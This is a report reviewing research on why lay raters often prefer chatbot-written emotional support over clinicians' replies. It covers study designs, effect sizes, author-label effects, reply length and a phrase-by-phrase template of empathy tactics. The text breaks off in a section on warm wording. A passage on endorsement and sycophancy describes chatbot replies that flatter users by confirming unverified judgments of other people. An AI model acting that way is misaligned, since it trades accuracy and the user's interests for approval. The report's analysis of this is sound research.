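# Lay preference for AI-written emotional support and its clinical appropriateness

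## What do studies compare when they rate a chatbot's reply against a clinician's?

Emotional support is the comfort, understanding and advice that people offer to someone in distress. People have long sought it from friends, family, helplines and therapists, and many now also turn to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce written replies. Around 25% of people report using AI for emotional support, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

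Researchers ask raters to compare AI-written replies with replies from doctors, therapists and ordinary people. The raters usually favour the AI's replies. It is less clear how much that preference should count, because a reader can find a reply warm even when a therapist would not send it. In this report, clinical appropriateness means how well a reply fits what trained professionals consider safe and useful for a particular person in a particular situation.

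In this report, the support-seeker is the person who wrote the message and receives the reply. An observer rates a reply that was meant for someone else. A lay rater has no clinical training, while a clinician rater has a licence or formal training in medicine or mental health.

### The usual study

The best-known example is a medical study, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer the public. Each question already had a doctor's answer. The researchers pasted each question into a new ChatGPT session and saved the reply. They removed phrases that would identify the chatbot, labelled the two replies 1 and 2 in random order, and gave the question and both replies to three licensed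 health professionals.

Each professional first had to choose the better reply, then rated the replies from 1 to 5 for the quality of their information and for "empathy or bedside manner". The researchers averaged the three professionals' scores.

Raters can prefer one reply but score the other higher for quality, which a count of preferences alone would miss. All three professionals preferred the chatbot's reply to someone who had hit their head on a metal bar while running, yet on average they rated the doctor's reply higher for quality (4.67 against 4.33). They rated the chatbot's reply much higher for empathy (4.67 against 2.33).

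Companies that build AI assistants also collect forced choices, called preference data, by asking people which of two or more replies to the same message they prefer. Developers use this data to train a reward model, which scores new replies, and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher.

Many of the questions on r/AskDocs are about physical problems, such as swallowed toothpicks and lingering coughs, more than distress. Other researchers write the messages themselves. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) used ten short first-person accounts, five of happy events and five of unhappy ones. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) used eighteen vignettes (short invented cases) about couples in therapy. Inventing the messages lets researchers control the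 content, but it means there is no real support-seeker whose reaction they can check.

Researchers mostly write their own rating scales. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies and found that 14 measured empathy with an unvalidated tool, meaning one that nobody had tested to see whether it measures empathy. The tool was usually a single question, and the ratings largely depend on what each rater took "empathy" to mean. The remaining study used an established ten-item questionnaire about consultations.

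### Where the designs differ

The human replies in these comparisons vary more than the phrase "AI versus clinicians" suggests. The doctors in the Ayers study were volunteers posting on a public forum, and their answers averaged 52 words against the chatbot's 211. A July 2026 Quartz article attributed the short answers to doctors having other patients to see. That is plausible, but forum posts don't show how long the doctors spent writing them, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of doctors' skill from that of their available time.

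Ovsyannikova and colleagues used two sets of writers. The first were crowdworkers, people paid for short online tasks. Ten of them wrote replies, and the research team kept the five who wrote most compassionately. The second set, the "expert humans" of the title, were five volunteers from a crisis helpline. They were trained to support people in distress, but over the telephone, which differs from writing a single paragraph to a stranger. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, hired freelancers with a psychology background for one study and set them no target length. For a second study, they used Reddit comments by people who had chosen to reply, taking the comment of at least 100 words that was top-rated by other users under each post.

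Hatch and colleagues gave the humans the best conditions of any of these groups. Their 13 experts, mostly clinical psychologists, had a month to write, had no length limit, and knew they were competing with ChatGPT. Fellow experts then voted for the strongest reply to each vignette, and only the winners were compared with ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT's prompt described at length the qualities of good therapy on which it would be rated, and the research team picked its best attempts. Because the replies on both sides were selected, the results are little evidence of what a tired therapist or a casual ChatGPT user would ordinarily produce. Lack of effort by the human writers probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since Shi and colleagues cite work in which paying people to write better replies did not narrow it.

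Who rates the replies matters just as much. Ayers and colleagues used clinicians who co-authored the paper, while Hatch and colleagues used a panel of 830 members of the American public. In all 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the raters were observers. Some were "patient proxies", such as people with lupus rating answers to other people's questions about lupus. They are closer to the patient's position, but they had not asked the questions themselves.

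Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, tried to narrow the gap between lay raters and real patients by telling raters to imagine that they were the patient. Each rater saw one question and one reply, rather than two replies side by side, where a longer or warmer reply makes the other look curt. The single-reply layout is closer to real use, because someone seeking support from a chatbot normally sees only one reply, but it requires many more raters.

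Most studies hide who wrote each reply so that raters judge only the text. This is useful for research on the writing itself, but people outside a study usually know who wrote the reply. Ruben and colleagues therefore told each rater that a doctor or a chatbot had written it, sometimes falsely, to measure the effect of the label separately from the effect of the words.

Shi and colleagues asked participants to recall a strong emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a human or AI partner for a five-minute text conversation. Participants knew which kind of partner they had, and afterwards they rated their own conversation. The raters were therefore the people seeking support, and they rated an exchange rather than a single reply. But the human partners were other participants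 with a one-line instruction to be supportive, so the study included no clinicians.

Most studies still compare single written replies, which leaves out much of clinical work. Only two of the 15 studies in the Howcroft review had professionals answer their own patients with access to their records. The single-reply format also handles questions badly. Ruben and colleagues excluded replies that asked the patient for more information, because such replies imply that the conversation continues. That was sensible for a study of single replies, but it left out clinicians' routine practice of finding out more before they commit to an answer.

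### One message, two replies

In an invented example, someone writes: "My sister didn't turn up to my birthday dinner last night. She obviously doesn't care about me, and I'm done making an effort."

One possible reply reads: "I'm sorry. Sitting there waiting for her must have hurt, and it makes sense that you're upset. She has shown you how little you matter to her, and you're right to stop trying."

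Another reads: "I'm sorry. Sitting there waiting for her must have hurt, and it makes sense that you're upset. Has she said anything since? There may be a reason you haven't heard yet, and you could find out before you decide what to do about her."

Both replies open with the same words of validation, which means telling someone that their feelings are understandable. *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters* defines validation as understanding and accepting another person's inner experience, "distinct from agreement or approval". The first reply then adds endorsement, which means agreeing with someone's account of what happened, who is to blame or what is right. It states the sister's motive as a fact and approves the decision to give up on her. The second reply asks a question and then reframes the evening by offering another way to interpret it.

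Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, turned this distinction into a scoring scheme. Their endorsement category covers agreement with the user's beliefs about causes and motives, agreement with the user's moral verdict, and language that intensifies emotion. Agreement with an unflattering verdict also counts, as it would if the message had said "I'm a terrible sister" and the reply agreed. Endorsement becomes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users, when the agreement sacrifices accuracy or the user's own interests.

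A clinician might choose the second reply because nobody in the exchange knows why the sister stayed away. She may have been ill or mixed up the date. She may also not care, and if she has done this every year for a decade, the answer to the question will reveal that. The first reply judges her from one side's account, and if it is wrong, it could damage a family relationship. Some therapies explicitly teach patients to separate feelings from facts. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* describes how dialectical behavior therapists pair validation with "Check the facts", an exercise for patients who reason that if they are angry, the other person must have done something wrong.

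The second reply is also risky, because a person who has just been stood up may hear "there may be a reason" as taking the sister's side. In the same work on youth mental health, validating an experience includes accepting it at face value, without immediately challenging it. Some clinicians would therefore send only the opening sentences and keep the rest for later, but a study that rates a single reply leaves out anything they would say later.

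Endorsement is sometimes right. If the message had said that a partner shoved the writer during an argument and that the writer felt to blame, good support would mean saying clearly that the partner was wrong, and neutrality would be a failure. Chi and colleagues accept that moral agreement can affirm someone who has been treated unfairly, and that tentative agreement can build rapport. They look for calibration, meaning whether a reply treats an uncertain interpretation as settled. The writer would have experienced the shove directly, but is only guessing that the sister is indifferent.

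Rating instruments do not always separate these concepts. When Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured how "responsive" a reply was, their definition of validation included agreeing with the person. On that measure, the first reply to the birthday message could score higher because it agrees with the person. Gueorguieva and colleagues, who label replies phrase by phrase, give "You're not overreacting" as an example of validation, though it also makes a small judgment about the facts.

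### Reading the numbers

Studies use different scales, so reviewers convert their results into a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores around their average. If chatbot replies average 3.8 out of 5, clinicians' replies average 3.2, and the standard deviation is 0.75, the standardized difference is 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

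Howcroft and colleagues translate a standardized difference of 0.87 as roughly two points on a ten-point scale, or a 73% chance that a rater would see the chatbot's reply as the more empathic of a pair. A standardized difference doesn't show whether either reply was good, since averages as low as 1.8 and 1.2 could also give a difference of 0.8. Some researchers, including Ruben and colleagues, divide the average difference by the spread of the differences within matched pairs, which can produce quite a different number from the same ratings.

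Kappa measures how closely two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the general form as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Two people who label replies "endorses" or "does not endorse" by tossing fair coins will agree half the time. If two real raters agree on 80% of replies and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

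Weighted kappa treats larger disagreements on an ordered scale as worse than smaller ones. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* (Li, Gao and Yu, 2023) describes the quadratic version, which gives each pair of scores a credit of 1 minus the squared distance between them, with distance measured as a fraction of the whole scale. Suppose two raters score twelve replies for endorsement as 0, 1 or 2. Each rater uses every score four times, and they match exactly on ten replies.

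| The two mismatched replies | Ordinary kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Scores one step apart (0 and 1) | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Scores at opposite ends (0 and 2) | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Some studies instead report an intraclass correlation or an alpha coefficient, which also measure agreement and can handle more than two raters. Both are read in much the same way, and values near 0 mean that raters hardly agree.

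Sensitivity and specificity describe how well one group of raters detects something that a reference group has marked. If clinicians find endorsement in 20 of 100 replies and lay raters flag 15 of those 20, the lay raters' sensitivity is 75%. If they leave 72 of the other 80 unflagged, their specificity is 90%. Both are needed because a rater who never flagged anything would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. Both also depend on the reference group's marks. Chi and colleagues counted endorsement as present only when two clinically trained annotators had each marked it, which keeps doubtful cases from counting as misses by the lay raters.

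## Do people rate AI-written support higher than support written by humans?

People usually rate AI-written support higher when they read a single written reply and don't know who wrote it. The difference is large in some studies and slight in others, and it depends partly on what readers believe about the author.

### The Reddit doctors, rated twice

The Ayers study of 195 questions from r/AskDocs made the result widely known in 2023. Its raters scored 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' replies. They preferred ChatGPT's reply 78.6% of the time.

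The raters were licensed health professionals, not patients. People often cite these figures as evidence of what patients prefer, but the study is better read as an early sign that clinicians can like a chatbot's replies too. ChatGPT's replies were also not reliably warm, since more than half were rated below "empathetic".

Ruben and colleagues later recruited lay Americans online to rate replies to 65 of the original questions, and analysed ratings from 1,454 of them. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 out of 5 for empathy, and the doctors' averaged 2.60. Participants also rated ChatGPT's replies higher for quality, trusted them more, and were keener to have a doctor answer them that way.

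The lay raters therefore agreed with the professionals about which replies were more empathic, but the gap in their ratings was smaller. Howcroft and colleagues put the standardized difference in the original study at 1.91. Ruben and colleagues report 0.56 using their matched-pairs method. The more usual calculation gives about 0.83, which is still less than half the original figure.

The professionals compared replies side by side without knowing who wrote them, while each lay rater saw a single reply with an author label. Either difference could have narrowed the gap between lay ratings of AI and human replies, so the results don't show that clinicians favor chatbot replies more than the public does.

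### Therapists who knew they were competing

The couple-therapy study by Hatch and colleagues is a harder test, because its therapists knew they were competing with ChatGPT. Fifteen experts signed up and 13 finished, nine of them with a background in couple therapy. Each wrote replies to nine of the 18 vignettes. Therapists who had answered one set of vignettes then voted on the replies to the other set, with ties settled by a random draw.

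The therapists voted on both which replies readers would take for a human's and which best showed the qualities of good therapy. A reply can do well on one criterion and badly on the other, so the winners were not necessarily the best therapy the group had written. Eight of the study's authors, most of them with expertise in couple therapy, chose ChatGPT's entries.

For each vignette, the 830 members of the public read either the therapist's reply or ChatGPT's, assigned at random, and guessed who had written it. They correctly identified the therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

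Results for individual vignettes varied widely around these averages. On one, 78% of readers correctly recognised the therapist's reply, while on another, two-thirds thought the therapist's reply came from ChatGPT. Readers evidently responded to cues in the wording, but these misled them almost as often as they helped.

Some evaluators identify AI-written replies far more reliably than chance. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medicines, three evaluators with different levels of expertise spotted at least 69 of the 70 chatbot replies. The physicians' answers had a median length of 77 words, compared with 186 for the chatbot's, whereas the therapists in the couples study had no reason to be brief.

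Participants in the couples study rated each reply they read from 1 to 7 on five statements: that it showed understanding of the speaker, was caring, was right for a therapy setting, was relevant to people of different backgrounds, and was something a good therapist would say. Hatch and colleagues based these statements on the "common factors" of therapy, the ingredients that successful therapies of different schools are supposed to share. On two of the five statements, lay participants judged clinical appropriateness directly, so a high total partly reflects the public's idea of a good therapist.

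The five ratings add up to a total between 5 and 35. ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.72 and the therapists' 26.12. Hatch and colleagues describe this gap as large, with a standardized difference (d) of 1.63.

That label seems inconsistent with the raw numbers. The gap is 1.60 points on a scale that spans 30, or about a third of a point on each seven-point statement. The published figure of 1.63 implies a standard deviation of about 0.98, but individual people's totals surely vary by more than that. Hatch and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.83 and 0.82 for the two averages. These probably measure the uncertainty in a statistical model's estimates of the averages, which shrinks as the number of ratings grows, rather than the spread of the ratings. Dividing 1.60 by 0.83 also gives about 1.9 rather than 1.63, and Hatch and colleagues do not state their formula.

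Elsewhere in the same paper, the model's predicted ratings have a standard deviation of about 3.1. Dividing the difference in average ratings by that gives d ≈ 0.5, a medium effect. The true effect is probably smaller, because this model had already accounted for whether a reader thought the author was a therapist or ChatGPT, so the actual ratings probably vary more than its predictions. The public preferred ChatGPT's replies to those of therapists who were trying to win by a modest margin.

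In four experiments with 556 participants, Ovsyannikova and colleagues also found that raters judged AI replies more compassionate than replies from crowdworkers and trained crisis-line volunteers. This held even when raters were told who had written each reply. The study included only five volunteers, who were working in an unfamiliar medium, but the result counts against the idea that AI outscores only careless amateurs.

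### The pooled results

In 13 of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the health professionals did. The reviewers also combined results from 13 studies, though not exactly the same 13, and found a pooled standardized difference of 0.87 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

The individual results behind that average differ widely. This selection includes the highest and the lowest:

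| What the messages were about | Who wrote the human replies | Standardized difference (positive favours AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a hospital | Patient relations officers | 2.08 |
| General questions on r/AskDocs (the Ayers study) | Physicians | 1.91 |
| Mental health questions on social media | Licensed mental health professionals | 0.97 |
| Messages to an internal medicine clinic | Physicians, nurses and other staff | 0.48 |
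| Lupus | Rheumatologists | 0.23 |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | 0.15 |
| Skin conditions | Dermatologists | −0.99 |

I², the share of the variation between results that chance would not explain, was 97%. The average of 0.87 is therefore a poor guide to any particular setting, and it is more useful to ask how the rows at the top differ from those at the bottom.

The results may differ partly because some professionals knew the patient. Doctors answered their own patients in the internal medicine study, where the AI's lead was well below average, and in the dermatology study in the last row, where the doctors scored higher. A doctor who knows a patient's history can write things that a chatbot cannot. Two studies are too few to confirm this explanation, and the dermatology study also used the older ChatGPT-3.5.

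The measuring instrument may also affect the result. The multiple sclerosis study was the only one that used an established questionnaire, and it found the smallest lead for ChatGPT in the pool, 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. This is again only one study, but it gives some reason to doubt that 0.87 is a reliable measure of the effect.

Another dermatology study, which the reviewers could not pool, also favoured the humans. It tested Med-PaLM 2, a model built for medical questions, without asking it to be empathic. Coders counted empathic phrases in the transcripts.

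Psychologists have pooled a partly different set of studies. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans. Its statistics come from *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, all 19 effect sizes in the meta-analysis favoured AI, and the pooled estimate was g = 0.54. Hedges' g is a standardized difference with a small correction for sample size, so it is comparable with the 0.87 from medicine.

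The two estimates do not clearly conflict, since 0.54 is at the lower edge of the medical interval. If the gap is real, the most likely reason is a difference in the human replies. Howcroft and colleagues included only studies that used messages from actual patients, and the people replying were mostly professionals answering an inbox or volunteering on a forum. APS Observer's *Teaching*, a column on the review by Ong and colleagues, describes the usual psychological study as one in which people and an AI both respond to a written description of someone who needs support. People who agree to write a supportive message for a study are at least trying to be supportive, while a doctor answering a question about a rash may not be.

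The experiment in which Gueorguieva and colleagues hired freelancers with a psychology background fits this explanation. The freelancers wrote about 234 words on average, as many as GPT-4 Turbo and more than the other two models. Raters still found all three models more empathic, with differences between 0.37 and 0.45. Giving people time and a reason to write well seems to remove much of the AI's lead, though not all of it. (The next section takes up the effects of length and wording.)

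A third meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), reports a difference of 1.02. It adds little new evidence, because it pooled only four studies and the review covers some of the same ones as Howcroft's, including the Ayers study.

These findings may not fully apply to someone using a chatbot today. All the comparisons that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed were of text, so they leave out tone of voice and everything else a person can offer face to face. The raters were observers, and later sections of this report cover studies in which patients rated the replies they received. The pooled medical estimate is also based entirely on ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which several generations of models have since replaced.

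Newer models seem to have kept the advantage, though not equally. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies to health questions from Reddit on ten criteria, including empathy. Physicians' replies drew far more negative ratings than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on every criterion except citing references. GPT-5 drew noticeably more disagreement than Gemini over whether its replies were empathetic. An advantage found for AI over humans therefore applies to the particular models tested and the instructions they were given.

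### When readers think they know the author

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Ong and colleagues use "AI advantage" for the higher ratings that AI-written text receives and "AI penalty" for the lower ratings that text receives when readers believe AI wrote it.

The cleanest way to measure the penalty for AI authorship is to change only the label on a reply. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies that did this with 6,282 people. Participants rated AI-written replies as more empathic when told that a human wrote them. The penalty was larger for whether the author seemed to share the person's feelings and to care than for whether the author seemed to understand. Participants were also willing to wait considerably longer for a human's reply when they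 could have had an AI's immediately.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found much weaker evidence of a penalty. They used short pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, 50 written by people and 50 by GPT-4, and chose the texts that earlier raters had thought most human. Each participant rated five texts, which were labelled as written by humans, labelled as written by AI, or left unlabelled.

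In the researchers' first experiment, with 641 participants, readers' satisfaction with the advice depended on its actual author rather than its label. The researchers had predicted that only the label would matter. GPT-4's advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.58 for the human advice, a standardized difference of 0.41. Readers also thought the writer of GPT-4's advice understood the friend better and was more motivated to help. Their ratings of whether the writer had had similar emotions or experiences did not reliably differ between the two.

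The effect of the label did not reach the strict threshold that Festor and colleagues had set in advance. But average ratings were lower under the AI label than under the human label on all four measures and for both kinds of text, which looks more like a small penalty than no penalty. For the overall quality of GPT-4's advice, the drop was about 0.2 points.

Two of the studies tested every combination of real and stated author, which allows a comparison of honest and false labels. The couples study allows a similar comparison, but its readers guessed the author.

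| Study and measure | AI reply, believed AI | AI reply, believed human | Human reply, believed human | Human reply, believed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues, empathy (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.65 | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Festor and colleagues, overall quality (1–5) | 3.91 | 4.13 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Hatch and colleagues, qualities of therapy (5–35) | 25.50 | 29.97 | 28.80 | 22.74 |

Labeling responses as AI-written reduced their advantage over human ones but did not eliminate it. When the labels were accurate, people rated ChatGPT's responses 0.72 points higher than those of the Reddit doctors, and GPT-4's 0.27 points higher than those of the human advice-givers.

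In the couples study the order is reversed, with replies that readers correctly attributed to a therapist scoring 3.3 points higher than those they correctly attributed to ChatGPT. Hatch and colleagues suggest that this may reflect an underlying "technophobia". But the study did not randomly assign readers' beliefs about who wrote each reply, and a reader may have guessed that a machine wrote a reply because it seemed cold. The last row is therefore poor evidence of how an honest label would affect ratings.

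The first row also has a weakness, because Ruben and colleagues dropped participants who could not correctly identify the author they had been told about, along with those who failed other checks. Of those who remained, 978 had been told the author was a physician and only 476 that it was a chatbot. If the groups started at similar sizes, many more people failed the checks after being told the author was a chatbot, perhaps because they missed the label or didn't believe it. The remaining raters may react to an AI label differently from those who were dropped.

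One small experiment found that labelling the source could fully reverse raters' preference for AI. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes work by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain, in which 84 graduate students in clinical psychology rated three excerpts from real therapy sessions and three generated by a customised version of ChatGPT. With the sources hidden, the students rated the AI's excerpts higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. When the researchers swapped the labels, the students favoured whatever they believed was human. When the researchers revealed the true sources, the students rated the human therapists higher on all three measures. The study shows that a label can shift even ratings of factual correctness, but it is weak evidence about the public, because the raters were trainee therapists with a professional stake in the answer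 and judged only six excerpts.

The same words can seem less empathic when they come from a machine. The Association for Psychological Science suggests this is because a friend who sits through a hard conversation gives up time and energy, while a chatbot gives up nothing. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) offers a related explanation, that empathy from another person is a sign of future closeness and commitment. On either account, the lower rating reflects more than prejudice, because a reader may be right that "I'm here for you" is a weaker promise from an AI. Blind ratings remove this consideration by design, so they test the writing fairly but don't fully test the support.

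### When people choose whom to talk to

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI, and gave them what they chose. Most chose the human, but participants rated the AI's empathy higher, even though they knew it came from an AI.

Because that design gave everyone their choice, only people who had wanted the AI rated it. Their high ratings might reflect the quality of the AI's replies or the sort of person who picks an AI.

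The August 2026 experiments by Shi and colleagues separate these possibilities because random assignment gave many participants a partner they had not picked. In two experiments, one with GPT-4o as the AI and one with Claude Opus 4.6, 944 people rated their conversations.

People who had chosen an AI rated their conversation much higher on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and the wish to continue if they got an AI than if they got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, those who got an AI did not give significantly higher ratings for empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue. They were somewhat more satisfied than those who got a human, but this difference appeared only when the researchers combined the two experiments.

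The AI did not seem to behave differently towards the two groups. Shi and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that scores replies in place of human raters, and the AI's messages scored the same for empathy whichever partner the person had wanted. The two groups differed in how they received the messages.

People assigned to a human partner rated the conversation much the same whether or not they had asked for one, which counts against the idea that being allowed to choose makes support feel better. A simpler explanation is that people differ in how well disposed they are towards AI. Those who chose the AI already expected it to be far less judgmental than a human and better at giving advice, while those who chose a human saw no difference in judgment and expected more support from a person. The researchers randomised the partner but could not randomise the preference, so they cannot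 rule out that the preference reflects some other trait.

Any average lead for AI in this section could come from nearly everyone liking its replies a little more, or from a large group liking them much more while the rest are indifferent. Shi and colleagues' results for live conversations with a known partner look like the second case.

The two research teams also got different results when they asked people to choose. Most of Wenger and colleagues' participants wanted a human, while 70% and 63% of participants in the two conversation experiments wanted the AI. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worried more about being judged in a live conversation than in a single exchange of messages. The human in the conversation experiments was also a stranger. In a survey before a separate month-long study, the same team asked about discussing personal matters without specifying that the human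 was a stranger, and more people preferred a human. They may have been thinking of a friend or a therapist, neither of whom was available in the experiments.

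## Which features of a reply raise its rating?

Chatbots write longer and warmer replies than people do, and either difference could explain why their replies are rated higher. The two are hard to separate because expressing warmth takes words, so the most useful comparisons are those in which the humans wrote as much as the AI.

### Length

Readers may take a long reply as a sign that the writer made an effort. In the Ayers study, ChatGPT wrote about four times as much as the doctors (211 words against 52). A quarter of the doctors' replies had 17 words or fewer, which leaves little room to both answer a medical question and acknowledge someone's fear.

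Ayers and colleagues checked whether raters preferred ChatGPT's replies because they were longer. Raters preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of all evaluations, in 71.4% of those where the doctor's reply was longer than the median, and in 62.0% of those where it was among the longest quarter. Doctors' longer replies evidently did better, but raters still preferred ChatGPT's most of the time.

However, this check did not compare replies of similar length. The longest quarter of the doctors' replies started at about 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's had at least 168. Doctors who write more may also take more care, so word count alone may not explain why the gap narrowed.

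Muthukumar (2025), in *Empathy AI in healthcare*, asked 30 people to rate replies to nine scenarios, such as telling a patient that the hospital had lost a blood sample. Longer replies scored higher for compassion, and length accounted for about 48% of the variation in average scores. But the analysis appears to pool replies by healthcare workers with those by ChatGPT and Claude. The AI replies were usually longer and always better liked, so any other advantage they had would also look like an effect of length.

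Muthukumar reports that the AI and human replies to one scenario differed by only 37 characters in length but by 1.6 points out of 5 in compassion. The 37-character figure seems wrong, because the paper prints two of the replies to that scenario, and Claude's has about 80 words while the human's has 39. If the figure were right, it would be good evidence that length doesn't explain the difference in ratings.

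The study by Gueorguieva and colleagues is a better test of the effect of length because its freelancers wrote long replies. These averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, while Llama 3.1's averaged 147 and Qwen2.5's averaged 166. Raters who did not know who had written each reply gave the three models between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, and the freelancers 3.71. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 therefore scored higher than the freelancers with roughly a third fewer words.

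Although the average word counts were equal, the freelancers' varied far more than those of Llama or Qwen, so some very short replies may have pulled down the freelancers' average rating. The researchers also asked the freelancers to write as a close friend and told them that length did not matter, while they asked the models to write as a "peer supporter" in 100 to 150 words. The difference in roles may explain some of the gap in ratings.

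*SENSE-7* (2025) compares AI replies only with one another, which avoids the differences between human and AI writers. In its 695 conversations, people rated the empathy of the chatbot they were talking to. The systems' average reply length ranged from about 650 to 1,830 characters, but length had no significant effect on the ratings, either turn by turn or over whole conversations. Perhaps length matters mainly when a reply is short enough to seem curt, and few chatbot replies are that short.

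A longer reply can also be worse. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT on questions about medicines, although ChatGPT's answers were more than twice as long. The scoring instructions in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) penalise replies over 300 words, on the grounds that very long replies may add to a distressed person's stress.

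Length therefore probably explains part of the AI's lead over doctors who wrote a line or two on Reddit. It does not explain why raters preferred AI to people who wrote just as much. (Whether raters' liking for length carries over into the training of AI assistants is a separate problem, covered later.)

### Ten tactics and a template

To find out what else differed, Gueorguieva and colleagues divided replies into phrases and labelled each phrase with one of ten "tactics". Seven of them appear in this invented reply to someone who has failed an accounting exam for the second time:

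| Phrase | Tactic | Code |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry. | Emotional expression: the writer's own reaction | X |
| You studied for months and still missed the pass mark. | Paraphrasing: restating the person's situation or feelings | P |
| Anyone would be upset. | Validation | V |
| You've shown real determination. | Empowerment: praise or encouragement | E |
| You could ask the exam board for feedback, | Advice | A |
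| since many boards explain where candidates lost marks. | Information | I |
| One exam won't decide your career. | Reframing, which the study calls reappraisal | R |
| Try to get some rest tonight. | Advice | A |

The other three tactics are asking questions, self-disclosure (sharing a similar experience of one's own) and assistance, which means offering to help personally.

The codes turn the reply into a string of letters, XPVEAIRA. If a writer gives three pieces of advice in a row, they count as a single A. The researchers then searched for a pattern that would fit as many of these strings as possible, using regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to search text. The longest version of their template is:

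`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

The `^` marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean "any of these", a plus sign means "one or more", and a question mark means "one or none". The pattern describes a reply that may open with an emotional reaction. It then paraphrases and validates, perhaps adds encouragement, and moves on to advice and information. After that it alternates between comfort and more advice.

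In the invented reply, X matches the optional opening, PV matches the next group, E matches the optional encouragement, and AI matches the first block of advice. R then matches the block of comfort, and the last A matches the second block of advice. The string ends before the template does, but the reply still fits completely because the researchers also counted replies that ended at an earlier stopping point.

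A different reply might read: "I failed that one twice myself. Which paper was it? You can borrow my notes." It consists of self-disclosure, a question and an offer of help, so even its first letter doesn't match. It could still be a good reply, especially from a friend.

Gueorguieva and colleagues measured how many replies fit the template and how much of each fitting reply it covered. They built the template using the 101 Reddit posts from their first study, then tested it on 1,000 posts in a second study, which used newer models and included replies by Reddit users.

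| Writer | Average words | Replies that fit | Share of a fitting reply covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers (first study) | 234 | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit users (second study) | 183 | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 179 | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 168 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 120 | 59.9% | 81.1% |

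The template fitted the new models less well than the old ones, as expected for a pattern tuned on earlier data, but it still fitted most of their replies.

The template is loose, though. It allows seven of the ten tactics in many possible orders and describes what each phrase does without specifying its wording, so two replies can both fit it with hardly a sentence in common. The figure for Reddit users is also low partly because 68% of them shared an experience of their own, which the template doesn't include. The freelancers fitted it more often, perhaps because of their training in psychology, but the researchers also could not rule out that a few of them had used AI.

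Freelancers and models both averaged between five and six different tactics per reply, and most freelancers also paraphrased (91%) and gave advice (89%). The models were more consistent, with each of the three validating in at least 90% of its replies.

The models also used more tactics per word. In the first study, dividing the average number of tactics by the average word count gives about seven per 100 words for each model, compared with five for the freelancers. This may be one reason a 150-word reply can seem more attentive than a 230-word one.

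An LLM labelled the replies in the second study because there were too many to label by hand. When the researchers tested it against human labels from the first study, it did well on advice and offers of help, moderately on validation, and poorly on reframing. The exact percentages for the second study are therefore less reliable than those for the first.

### Warm wording in other comparisons

Ruben and colleagues had research assistants code 65 pairs of replies from the Ayers study without knowing who wrote them. Five or six assistants scored the features of each reply from 1 (absent) to 3 (very present).

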